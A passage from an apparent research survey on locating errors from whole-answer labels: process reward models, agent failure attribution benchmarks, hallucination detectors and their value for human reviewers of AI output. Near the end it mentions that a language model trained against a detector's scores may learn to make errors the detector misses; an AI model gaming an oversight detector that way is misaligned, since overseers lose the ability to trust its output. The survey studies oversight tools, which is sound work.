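| 2 | Notes the wedding year as 1897, the year her first daughter was born | First error | 0.20 |
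| 3 | Finds that she won her first Nobel Prize in 1903 | Correct | 0.05 |
| 4 | Subtracts and gets six | Follows from step 2 | 0.15 |
| 5 | Searches for a page that confirms the six-year gap and finds none | Consequence | 0.60 |
| 6 | Rewords the search three times and still finds none | Consequence | 0.80 |
| 7 | Answers "six years" | Follows from step 4 | 0.50 |

With these scores, max pooling would put all the blame on step 6, while noisy-or would put 34% there and 9% on step 2. It makes sense that outcome labels would lead to these scores, because repeated failed searches are common in failed runs, while a plausible year looks the same in failed and successful ones. Step 6 is good evidence that the run will fail, but a developer who fixed the agent's search habits would still get the wrong answer.

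The label would also mislead if the agent had corrected its mistake. If it had reopened the biography at step 6 and found 1895, it would have answered "eight years", and training would have treated step 2 as correct.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem downstream contamination. In one of their real examples, an agent's wrong click at step 12 led to an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover in the later steps also went wrong.

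### Learning step rewards from whole runs

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, applied MIL to runs by simulated agents. Each run was a bag, each step was an instance, and the label was the run's total reward. The model had to recover the reward for each step. They wanted to allow for rewards that depend on earlier events, as when a person's opinion of one moment in a video depends on what they have already seen.

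In a task called Key, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns one point for every step in a treasure zone, but only after it has visited another zone to collect a key. The model's only input is the agent's position, and the same position can be worth 0 or 1 depending on whether the agent has the key. Of three similar tasks, one has a reward that changes sign halfway through, one has a treasure zone that moves, and one has a charging zone that raises the treasure's value. The fifth task is a version of the game Lunar Lander in which the craft has to land, wait, take off again and hover.

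Early and colleagues compared four models. The simplest scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three use an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. One of these predicts only the total, from its memory at the end of the run. Its reward for a step is the total it would predict just after the step minus the total it would predict just before. The other two score every step during training and add up the scores, and the better of them also feeds the current step directly into its final layers.

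The table shows the mean squared error (lower is better) on Key and on Dial, an artificial problem in which each instance has a value and turns a dial by some amount. An instance's reward is its value multiplied by the dial's current setting.

| Model | Key, totals | Key, steps | Dial, totals | Dial, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores steps without memory | 7.764 | 0.011 | 5.489 | 0.954 |
| LSTM, predicts only the total | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.434 | 0.244 |
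| LSTM, scores each step | 0.488 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| LSTM, scores each step with a direct view of it | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.121 | 0.022 |

In Key, the model that predicts only the total was the best at predicting totals. Its average error on single steps was ten times the best model's and about the same as that of the model without memory, though this error varied a lot between training runs. Early and colleagues suggest the error was high because the model never computed step rewards during training. The two models that scored each step recovered the rewards well, so a model can use information from earlier steps and still give each step a meaningful score.

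These labels contained much more information than an outcome label does. In Key, the total equals the number of rewarded steps, so a total of 37 shows that 37 steps were rewarded, while a pass-or-fail label would show only that at least one was. The totals also came from a program that had access to the true rewards, and Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find it easier to give less direct feedback. The method tolerated wrong labels fairly well. When they swapped labels between runs, the best model usually outperformed the memoryless model trained on perfect labels until they had swapped at least 30%.

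Agents trained on the learned rewards performed well, and on two tasks they outperformed agents trained on the true rewards. Some errors in the predicted rewards may have made the task easier to learn, which is one explanation Early and colleagues consider. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that the step rewards it was trained on are accurate.

### Step scores from outcome labels

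In research on mathematical reasoning, a process reward model scores each step. A high score means a good step, the opposite of the suspicion scores above. Training such a model usually requires people to judge every step, so several groups have tried to get step scores from outcome labels instead.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model and train one of them. The score for step $t$ depends on how much training changed the probability of the tokens in that step:

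$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained copy's probability for token $y_i$ given the tokens before it, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original's, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant set to 0.05. If training halves the probability of a step, that step's score is $0.05 \ln 0.5 \approx -0.035$. The score of the whole solution is the sum of its step scores, and training fits that sum to the outcome label without using any step labels.

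Because the total is a plain sum, the label "wrong" lowers every step's score at the same rate, including those of the correct steps. In the Curie run, steps 1 and 3 would get as much blame as step 2, and only comparison with other runs can distinguish the wrong step from the correct ones.

Yuan and colleagues prove a result that seems to promise more. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the scores up to step $t$, and let $r$ be the score of a complete solution. Then

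$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the original model might continue from step $t$. The sum so far is thus a kind of average of the final scores still to come. The proof is short. By definition, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the trained copy's probability for the solution divided by the original's. Averaging over the original's continuations cancels its probabilities for them, leaving the trained copy's probabilities, which add up to 1. But this holds for any two language models, even if one of them was trained on random labels. It shows that the step scores are consistent with the model's *own* scores for whole solutions, which may be wrong.

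Yuan and colleagues describe an older method, Math-Shepherd, which estimates a step's quality by having a language model continue the solution several times from that step and a program check how many continuations reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, each problem takes 80 continuations. Yuan and colleagues calculate that collecting the data takes 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes alone.

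The simplest version labels a step good if any continuation succeeds. Suppose an agent that continues from step 2 of the Curie run has a 20% chance of noticing the wrong year. With eight tries, there is an 83% chance that at least one succeeds and the wrong step is labeled good. A correct step on a very hard problem can also be labeled bad. If continuations from it succeed only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight fail. Using the share of successes as the label keeps a single success from deciding it, but a low share can still mean either a bad step or a hard problem.

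*AutoPSV* (2024) replaces the continuations with a second model. It trains this model on partial solutions labeled with the outcome of the full solution, so the model's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. It then marks the first step where the estimate falls sharply. *FreePRM* (2025) copies the outcome label onto every step, as in Doran and Ray's ranking method, and adds a "buffer" probability that absorbs some of the resulting labeling errors.

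### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench, a benchmark of about 3,400 solutions to math problems, measures how well these scores locate errors. People marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. A model gets credit for a flawed solution only if it picks that step, and for a correct solution only if it flags nothing. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, so a model that never flags anything scores zero.

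Jia and colleagues compared their MIL model with other methods on this benchmark. They also used each model to pick the best of 8, 32 or 64 solutions to a problem. This mainly tests whether the model can evaluate whole solutions. PQM, in the third row, learns to rank steps using an estimate of where the first error is.

| Method | First-error F1, 3B model | First-error F1, 7B model | Accuracy of the picked solution, 7B model |
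|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit rewards (Yuan and colleagues) | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| MIL with softmax weighting | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |

MIL had the best average in every column, which is good evidence that it can compete with methods designed for this problem. But an F1 of 40 isn't high, and scores varied widely between problem sets. With the 7B model, the F1 was 65.7 on the easiest set and 19.9 on the hardest. Implicit rewards and PQM both did better on the hardest set.

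Implicit rewards located errors better than Math-Shepherd but were worse at picking solutions. Yuan and colleagues, however, found implicit rewards better at picking the best solution. They also found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. They did not test how well either method locates the wrong step.

The softmax weighting explains part of the difficulty with longer solutions. Jia and colleagues prove that training on outcome labels can recover the correct label for every partial chain if the temperature is low enough. The proof also assumes that no correct partial chain is too much more common in flawed solutions than in correct ones, which is Doran and Ray's condition in another form. But they set the temperature to 1 in their main experiments. Suppose a perfect scorer gives 1 to every partial chain that contains an error and 0 to the others. If the first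 error in a ten-step solution is at step 4, seven partial chains score 1, and the solution's score is 0.86. If the first error is at step 10, the solution's score is only 0.23, and training would push it up by raising the scores of earlier, correct steps. At a temperature of 0.1 the score would be above 0.99, but each flawed solution would then provide less training signal for its other errors.

Much of the remaining error may come from the labels. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues took solutions in which people had already marked the first error and derived one label per solution from those marks, so the labels satisfied the standard assumption by construction. With a temperature of 0.2, the MIL model nearly matched a model trained on the step marks. The experiment used a different language model and different data, so its results aren't directly comparable with those in the table,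 but they suggest that when the label really depends on the steps, a model can learn nearly as well without being given the error's location. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their method still lags behind models trained on people's step labels. The solutions they used were also short, typically with fewer than a few dozen steps.

### What the theory of outcome labels covers

A theorem about reinforcement learning might seem to settle whether step labels are necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner that sees complete runs and the total reward for each. It picks the step rewards whose sums best fit the totals. The theorem concerns how well these learned rewards evaluate a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. If $J(\pi)$ is the true average total for policy $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average according to the learned rewards,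 then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

There are $N$ runs of $H$ steps each, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure $C$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches a situation and takes a given action there more often than the policy that produced the data. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant."

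Surprisingly, the coverage term compares single steps instead of whole runs. Few runs in the data will closely match a long run by a new policy, so comparing whole runs can make the bound exponentially worse. According to the theorem, using outcome labels instead of step labels multiplies the data needed by a factor that is only polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large, since keeping the same bound with four times as many steps takes 64 times as many runs.

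The theorem bounds the error in a policy's average total reward. It doesn't show that the learned step rewards are right because, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie themselves point out, large errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. If step A is always followed by step B, the learner can move reward from one to the other without changing any total, as with the Curies' wedding year and the town of Sceaux.

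With language models, a learner could match the totals in an even simpler way. The model's input at the last step contains the whole run, so the learner could give every earlier step zero and put the entire outcome on the last one. All the totals would be right, but the scores would not show where the run went wrong. Max pooling on partial chains collapsed in the same way. The coverage condition is also much harder to satisfy when each situation contains all the previous text, because two runs never share a situation after they diverge. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that covering steps then essentially means covering whole runs.

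Their second result compares two scores from repeated continuations: the chance of success after a step, and the *change* in that chance caused by the step, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. Suppose the agent in the Curie run has a 90% chance of success before step 2 and a 20% chance after it, and the chance stays at 20% for the next few steps. Step 2 and those later steps all get the same low score if they are judged by the chance of success. The advantage is −0.7 at step 2 and zero at those later steps, so it points to the error.

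They prove that an agent trained to maximize the advantage will learn the same best behaviour as one trained on the true reward, while training on the chance of success can lead to worse behaviour. But this holds for the advantage of any policy, and the blame a step gets can depend on which policy is used. If a more careful agent took over after step 2 and always rechecked its sources, the chance of success would stay near 90%, and step 2 would get almost no blame. Both sets of scores would be equally valid for training, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the set that can be used to locate the wrong year.

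### Failure attribution in agent runs

Agent researchers call this problem *failure attribution*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the system to fail. *Step accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which a method picks exactly that step. In a system with several agents, *agent accuracy* only requires picking the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps in a run.

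The best-known benchmark, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs, each with one marked step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes its tasks as web browsing, coding and questions about files such as spreadsheets and videos. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in the original tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. That paper also cites a later method based on causal inference that reached 36.2%.

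Newer benchmarks differ from earlier ones in size or in what counts as a correct answer. Who&When Pro has about 12,000 failed runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, which also counts a prediction as correct if it is within a fixed number of steps of the marked one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows more than one failure-inducing step, which suits joint errors better. TRAIL (2025) belongs with work that classifies agents' errors by type.

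Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested many methods on several of these sets. The table shows step accuracy for two of them. ErrorProbe prompts a language model, here GPT-4o, to diagnose the run in several stages. SOAP is their own method, here with a 9-billion-parameter model. CaptainAgent and Magentic-One are the agent systems that produced the runs.

| Failed runs | Number of runs | Average steps | ErrorProbe | SOAP |
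|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, CaptainAgent | 126 | 8.7 | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 85 | 20.5 | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 91 | 29.3 | 28.3% | 23.2% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One | 58 | 51.6 | 21.8% | 34.5% |

Both methods did best on the shortest runs, but length doesn't fully explain their accuracy. SOAP did better on runs averaging 52 steps than on runs averaging 29, and the two agent systems probably fail in different ways. As runs get longer, accuracy also falls much more slowly than the odds of guessing correctly at random. A random guess is right at least 10% of the time in the shortest set, where no run has more than ten steps, and 2% of the time in a 52-step run. So these methods narrow the search considerably on long runs, even though they usually pick the wrong step.

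Agents now take on much longer tasks than the ones in these runs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated in March 2025 that the best models would succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour, and task lengths have grown quickly since. The longest run in the table's four sets has 130 steps, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about how well anyone can find the first error in a much longer run. The language models used as judges are also out of date, and current ones may well do better.

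### Methods that use no step labels for training

SOAP learns from failed runs without knowing which step was wrong. It feeds each run to an open language model and averages the model's hidden states over each step. It then finds the main directions in which these averages lie, and scores a step as suspicious if its average aligns only weakly with a chosen group of those directions. The method assumes that most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the wrong ones should look unusual.

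A second stage tries to move blame from consequences to causes. It uses the language model's self-attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one. Step $i$ then gets the score

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma B_i,$$

where $S_i$ is its original score, $B_i$ is the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. On the short Who&When runs, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the other three sets in the table it added between one and two and a half points.

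The correction works best when a conspicuous step draws directly on the error. In one real run, the original score was highest at the final step, which only restated the wrong answer. The correction moved the blame four steps back, to an agent that had misread a program's structure. The correction would help less in the Curie run. Suppose step 6 draws mainly on step 5, steps 5 and 7 draw mainly on step 4, and step 4 draws mainly on step 2. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and the suspicion scores in the earlier table, step 5 would rise to 1.08, the highest score. Step 2 would reach only 0.29, because it gains only from step 4, which has a low suspicion score.

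SOAP as a whole also depends more on step labels than its training does. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used marked errors in a fifth of the runs to choose the directions and other settings. On the short Who&When runs, before the second stage, accuracy was 39.2% with the chosen directions, 12.7% with the most prominent ones, and 13.2% with random ones. About 25 runs with marked errors therefore made a large difference. On the long Who&When runs, the most prominent directions did as well as the chosen ones, but the test set had only 29 runs, so one run changes accuracy by more than three points.

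*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* introduces OAT, a method that learns patterns only from successful runs and flags steps that depart from them. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests, OAT's step accuracy was 16.7% on the short Who&When runs and 10.1% on the long ones. These tests were demanding because the researchers had trained OAT on successful runs from a different collection of tasks.

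Neither method uses the contrast between failed and successful runs, which is MIL's source of evidence. SOAP instead assumes that errors are rare and look different. That assumption may be weak for agents. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the hidden states that such methods use and found that root-cause steps were only slightly separated from the others.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) does use both outcomes. It trains a model to estimate, at every step, the chance that a run will succeed, based on the run so far and a few finished runs on the same task. Comparing runs on the same task is a good way to stop a model from relying on task difficulty. But the model is trained to predict the outcome, so a fall in its estimate could mark either the error or the error's first visible consequence. In the Curie run, the estimate might not fall until step 5.

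Nobody appears to have published a test of multiple-instance learning (MIL) itself on agent failure attribution, though the materials for one mostly exist. To check whether SOAP could learn from new data, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran both agent systems again on questions from the sources behind Who&When, and got both successes and failures. An experimenter could label each of those runs by its final answer, train a MIL model on them, and test it on the marked steps in Who&When. The model should be compared with a rule that always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through, since such a rule beat the probe for mathematical reasoning, and with a rule that picks the first failed search or tool call. If the MIL model agreed with the second rule most of the time, it would have learned to find steps like step 5 of the Curie run rather than steps like step 2.

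## Cost and value for human oversight

A reviewer who can check only part of a long answer wants the false claims to be in that part. A practical measure is recall at $k$, the share of errors found when the reviewer reads only the $k$ highest-scoring passages:

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{false claims among the top } k}{\text{false claims in the answer}}.$$

Choosing $k$ of an answer's $n$ claims at random finds $k/n$ of its false claims on average. Claims are ranked only against others in the same answer, so a detector can't raise this share merely by telling flawed answers from clean ones.

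### Ten flags in a hundred claims

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, two of them false, and a detector flags the ten most suspicious. If each claim takes two minutes to check, checking the flagged claims takes 20 minutes and checking all of them takes more than three hours. Ten claims picked at random would include at least one error 19% of the time and both errors less than 1% of the time.

If the ten flagged claims include both errors, the reviewer also checks eight true claims and ends up with a correct report. If they include only one, recall at 10 is 50%, and one of the 90 unflagged claims is still false. The error rate among unflagged claims is then 1.1%, compared with 2% for all claims before the detector ran, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a claim is true.

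Reviewers may treat it as much stronger evidence than that. Suppose a proper check is always right, and a reviewer who skims the report without a detector notices 40% of the errors. With the detector, the reviewer checks the ten flagged claims properly. They might skim the rest as before, or trust it and notice only 10% of the errors there.

| Share of errors the detector flags | Errors found if the reviewer still skims the rest | Errors found if the reviewer trusts the rest |
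|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 94% | 91% |

A trusting reviewer is worse off with the first detector than with none. On these assumptions, the detector has to flag at least a third of the errors to help such a reviewer.

If the scores of true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, flagging the highest-scoring tenth of claims catches a third of the errors when AUROC within the answer is about 0.73, and 70% when it is 0.90. Perplexity needs no labels and had an AUROC of 0.76 on the entities in long answers, so under the same assumption it would catch about 39%. A detector trained on whole-answer labels has to beat that to justify collecting them, and nobody appears to have published such a detector's recall at $k$ on long factual answers.

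### Checking claims against sources

The alternatives to MIL differ mainly in what they need.

| Approach | Labels for training | Needed for each new answer |
|---|---|---|
| MIL | One verdict per answer | One pass of a small detector |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Few or none | A source that settles each claim |
| Detector trained on marked spans | Error locations from people or other models | One pass of a small detector |
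| Probe on a second model | Error locations | A second model to read the answer |
| Strong model asked to quote the error | None | A call to that model, preferably with sources |

SAFE, a pipeline from 2024, has a language model extract claims from an answer and search for evidence on each one. In *ENOKI*, Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026) compared it with several other systems, including their own, Enoki. Enoki extracts short facts tied to the original wording and adds detail to them in stages. From the Curie answer it might extract "she married Pierre Curie" and then "she married Pierre Curie in 1897". If the source supports the first but not the second, the error must be in the year.

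The table shows F1 for deciding whether each sentence contains an error. All the systems ran on the same three test sets. The times are for RAGTruth, a collection of texts that language models wrote from supplied documents.

| System | FactCheck-Bench | ANAH | RAGTruth | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (8B model) | 62.1 | 35.5 | 66.4 | 1.25 |
| Claimify (8B model) | 70.7 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 11.02 |
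| Enoki (120B model) | 59.6 | 56.4 | 76.4 | 7.88 |
| Enoki (small encoder) | 63.0 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 0.09 |
| Whole sentences, no claim extraction | 67.4 | 74.8 | 60.8 | – |

Comparing whole sentences with the source was the best of these methods on ANAH and the worst on RAGTruth. Extracting claims therefore doesn't reliably improve the verdict on a sentence, though it does show which part of the sentence failed the check.

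The differences in speed are small compared with the time a human reviewer needs. SAFE and Claimify extracted about 2.5 claims per RAGTruth sentence, so a 100-claim report would have about 40 sentences. Claimify would need a little over seven minutes for it and the small version of Enoki under four seconds, while a person would need more than three hours. These times appear to leave out the search for evidence, because the test sets supply it. Even so, where good sources exist, saving computation is a poor reason to prefer MIL. Its advantage is that it can score a new answer without a source, which matters for private information, new results and steps in an argument.

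### Detectors trained on marked errors

Training on marked errors works very well on text like the training text. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, ran seven detection methods on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the errors. The best of the trained detectors was trained on human-marked errors in RAGTruth. Its span F1, computed over tokens, was 86.5 on RAGTruth's question-answering texts but 32.3 on FaithBench, a set of summaries. Its average over six kinds of task was 51.8, compared with 49.8 for GPT-5-mini with a simple prompt.

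Trained detectors also tend to flag errors at the rate they occurred in the training data. One detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained an error, flagged far too much where errors were rare. A reviewer who always reads the top ten passages avoids part of this problem, because only the ranking matters. However, the reviewer then wastes ten checks on every answer without errors.

*ToolHACE* has a similar comparison for answers based on the output of software tools. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's own marked spans had a span F1 of 79. The same model trained on four other collections scored between 34 and 47, while three prompted language models scored between 66 and 68. These figures cover only flawed answers whose type of error the model had identified. Several detectors scored 87 to 91 on whole responses but only 25 to 35 on spans, so a high detection score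 is again a poor guide to localization.

The best argument for MIL may be that an organization's own verdicts come from the kind of answer it wants to check, while the marked errors it could download usually don't. Changing the source of the marked errors lowered the ToolHACE model's score by at least 32 points, several times the gap of six to ten points that Goyal and Durrett found between whole-summary labels and word labels. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and none of these benchmarks appears to include a detector trained only on whole-answer labels. Still, cheap whole-answer labels from the right domain could plausibly train a better detector than detailed labels from another domain.

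In some domains, other language models can supply the marks. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* introduces TokenHD, a detector trained on about 49,000 mathematical solutions. Four "critic" models marked the errors in each solution, and the training label was a weighted average of their marks. On one test set of 500 problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector had a token F1 of 64.6 on flawed solutions. The critics scored 71.4 (o4-mini), 55.1 (QwQ-32B), 46.6 (GPT-4.1) and 44.0 (a small DeepSeek model), so the detector beat three of the four while running much faster. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference marks, so the scores partly measure agreement with those two models. Human raters gave a sample of the marks 4.63 out of 5.

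TokenHD's performance also depends on the domain of its training data. Trained on mathematics alone, it scored 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems, and adding programming examples raised these scores to 73.6 and 70.2. Anyone who can afford to run critic models on their own answers can get detailed labels in their own domain, which weakens the argument for MIL wherever the critics can recognize the errors.

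### Probes on a second model

Users of a commercial model can't read its hidden states, but a detector may be able to use another model's instead. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, fed the finished text to a second model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. In their most careful comparison, the second model had 1.7 billion parameters, the model that wrote the answers had 7 billion, and the task was to find the token where each error began. The probe's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.242, against 0.221 for the best probe on the original model's hidden states and 0.005 for guessing.

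That difference is too small to show that the outside model is better, because the test had only 57 error starts and one training run, and two simpler probes worked better with the original model. But the result is decent evidence that an outside model can work nearly as well. The probes were trained on marked spans, but a MIL detector could use the second model's states in the same way, though it would miss any signs of uncertainty found only in the model that wrote the answer.

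### Asking a strong model to point

The simplest alternative is to ask a capable language model to quote the false sentence. This worked poorly not long ago. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) planted errors in answers to science questions, and GPT-4o located only 47% of the swapped terms. Across the models they tested, 61% of the wrong guesses had nothing to do with the error. Many were prominent technical terms, so the models seem to have picked whatever stood out.

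Newer models do better when they have a source. In Huang and Lane's tests, GPT-5-mini had reference material for each text, and its marks overlapped with 74.9% of the 10,066 spans people had marked. Letting it reason before answering raised its average F1 from 42.5 to 49.8. GPT-5.4 classified the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed and judged the human label wrong for 64% of them. No expert checked those judgments, so the true share could be quite different, but some of the apparent misses were probably correct text.

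Without a source, the results are much worse on errors that people find hard to notice. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) had GPT-5.4 mark the wrong words in Japanese newspaper articles without searching. On errors the researchers created by swapping words, its word F1 was 52.0. It was usually right when it marked a word (79% precision) but missed most of the errors (39% recall). On 147 real errors that the newspaper later corrected, F1 was only 16.9. Editors had missed all of these before publication, so they are close to the errors that an overseer most needs help with. Today's best models are stronger than GPT-5.4, and search would help, so the 16.9 serves more as a warning about real errors than as an estimate of what is possible now.

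Whole-answer labels are useful even to someone who prefers one of these alternatives. Every flag in an error-free answer is a false alarm, so answers reliably labeled as clean can be used to measure any detector's false-alarm rate without further annotation. Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors in flawed answers are, which whole-answer labels don't show.

### The cost of pointing to an error

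The best measurements of how long it takes to mark errors come from translation research. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), bilingual annotators read each paragraph of a translation, marked the errors as minor or major, and gave the paragraph an overall score. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 under an older scheme that also requires the type of each error. The study had no timings for people who gave only an overall score, so the extra time needed for marking is unknown. It must be less than 34 seconds, because that figure includes reading the original and the translation.

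Marking the false claim adds a lot of information for the effort. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, the verdict on a 100-claim answer carries about 0.56 bits, while identifying one claim among the 100 takes 6.6 bits. A reviewer who has already found an error but records only "flawed" discards most of what they learned.

The overall score is still worth keeping because it reflects some errors that reviewers notice but don't mark. To test attention, the translation researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words. Annotators marked only 56% of these obvious errors, but they scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time. Even if annotators who noticed nothing gave the damaged version a lower score half the time by chance, about 72% of the errors must have been noticed, which is more than were marked.

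A few marked errors can also make a large collection of verdicts more useful. About 25 marked runs greatly improved SOAP's accuracy on short agent runs, and Jia and colleagues needed marked steps to choose a temperature. Around 100 marked errors would be enough to estimate recall at 10 to within about ten percentage points.

The two kinds of label can also be used in the same training run. TokenHD's developers threw away solutions with wrong final answers if the critics found no error in them. The outcome label shows that the critics missed something in these solutions, so discarding them removes examples of the errors that are hardest to find. A MIL loss could keep them as positive bags, while the marked solutions trained the token scores directly. SLR-NLI, which learned from sentence labels and human highlights together, gained at most a few points of span accuracy from the highlights,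 but its texts were single sentences, with few places where an error could occur.

### When a verdict is all there is

Whether to use MIL depends largely on who or what produces the verdict. Failed tests and answers that don't match a key supply many labels at almost no cost, but no one can be asked where the error is. Old archives of accepted and rejected work are similar if the reviewers have moved on and left no notes.

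Users who report that an answer is wrong usually have a particular statement in mind, and selecting it on a form would take them a few seconds. Some users will know only that the advice didn't work, so the selection should be optional. A complaint without one can still be used as a label for the whole answer.

An editor who rejects a report could also underline the reason. A rejection alone is a poor label for locating false claims, because the editor may have rejected a report that contains none over its length or tone. Newspaper corrections naturally give the location of the error, since a notice that a figure was wrong has to identify the figure. Iwamoto and colleagues started from 234 such notices, which already contained the locations.

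### Reviewers who see highlights

Even accurate flags save time only if reviewers change how they read. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), translation experts corrected error marks that software had already made. This took 12% less time than marking errors from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German, and the quality of the ratings improved. The experts presumably still read everything, which would explain both the small time savings and the better ratings. In the 100-claim example, by contrast, the whole saving came from leaving 90 claims unchecked. A reviewer who reads the rest for full protection probably gives up most of the time saving.

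*HoT* (2025) tested highlights on 63 students, who each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. The students were faster when each answer highlighted the facts it relied on. The paper also cites a 2019 study in which good highlights saved people time and poor ones made their decisions less accurate. The highlights in *HoT* marked supporting facts, so the result is only weak evidence about flags on suspected errors. Yang and colleagues did test marks on suspect sentences, but their readers decided too quickly to have checked those sentences.

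Flags can change a reviewer's judgement for good or bad reasons. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-judged examples from two existing data sets after seeing which spans language models suspected and why. The share counted as hallucinated rose from 18.4% to 20.5% in one data set and from 51.9% to 56.2% in the other. The paper attributes the rise partly to subtle errors that the original annotators had overlooked, but also finds that seeing the models' output influenced the decisions. A clearer trial would plant known errors and randomly assign reviewers to see correct flags, misplaced flags or none. It should separately count the errors found in unflagged text, because reviewers who trust the flags too much would miss errors there.

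Finding the right passage also helps only if the reader can tell what is wrong with it. In one TokenHD experiment, GPT-4o-mini retried problems it had got wrong. It corrected 16.9% of them when told only that its answer was wrong, 19.9% when the detector highlighted the suspect text, and 20.3% when shown the reference locations. Better localization could hardly have helped this model. A human expert might gain much more from being shown the wrong wedding date, because they could look up the correct one in a minute.

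### Errors that reviewers never notice

For oversight, the most serious limit of MIL is that it learns from what reviewers notice. If they never notice a certain kind of plausible wrong date, training on the answers they marked clean lowers the date's score as it would for a true claim. Sometimes the date appears beside an error that reviewers do notice, but then the label also counts against the true claims in that answer. The detector might still flag such dates if they resemble errors that reviewers catch, for example because the language model was equally uncertain about both, but training on these labels makes that less likely.

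Reviewers differ a lot in what they notice. Professionals who annotated a set of translations for the translation researchers marked 0.53 errors per paragraph, while an earlier team of professionals, using the same scheme on the same paragraphs, had marked 3.37. A detector trained on the later team's verdicts would accept many paragraphs that the earlier team considered flawed.

Detectors trained on human marks share this limit, and those trained on critics' marks tend to miss the errors that the critics miss. Claim-by-claim checking depends on its sources and the model that reads them, so it can find errors that no reviewer has noticed. It is therefore the better choice for oversight where suitable sources exist, even if MIL gives a similar F1 on errors that people have already marked. Training a language model against any detector's scores can make those scores less reliable, because the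 model may learn to make errors that the detector misses.

An organization can at least measure what its reviewers miss. It can plant several kinds of errors and see which kinds reviewers overlook, but this only covers the kinds someone thought to plant. To find others, reviewers could check two randomly chosen unflagged claims in each report along with the ten flagged ones. If one of the 90 unflagged claims is false in a typical report, this would find about 11 missed errors in 500 reports and take four extra minutes per report. Reviewers would have to look these claims up, because they missed such errors when they only read the report.
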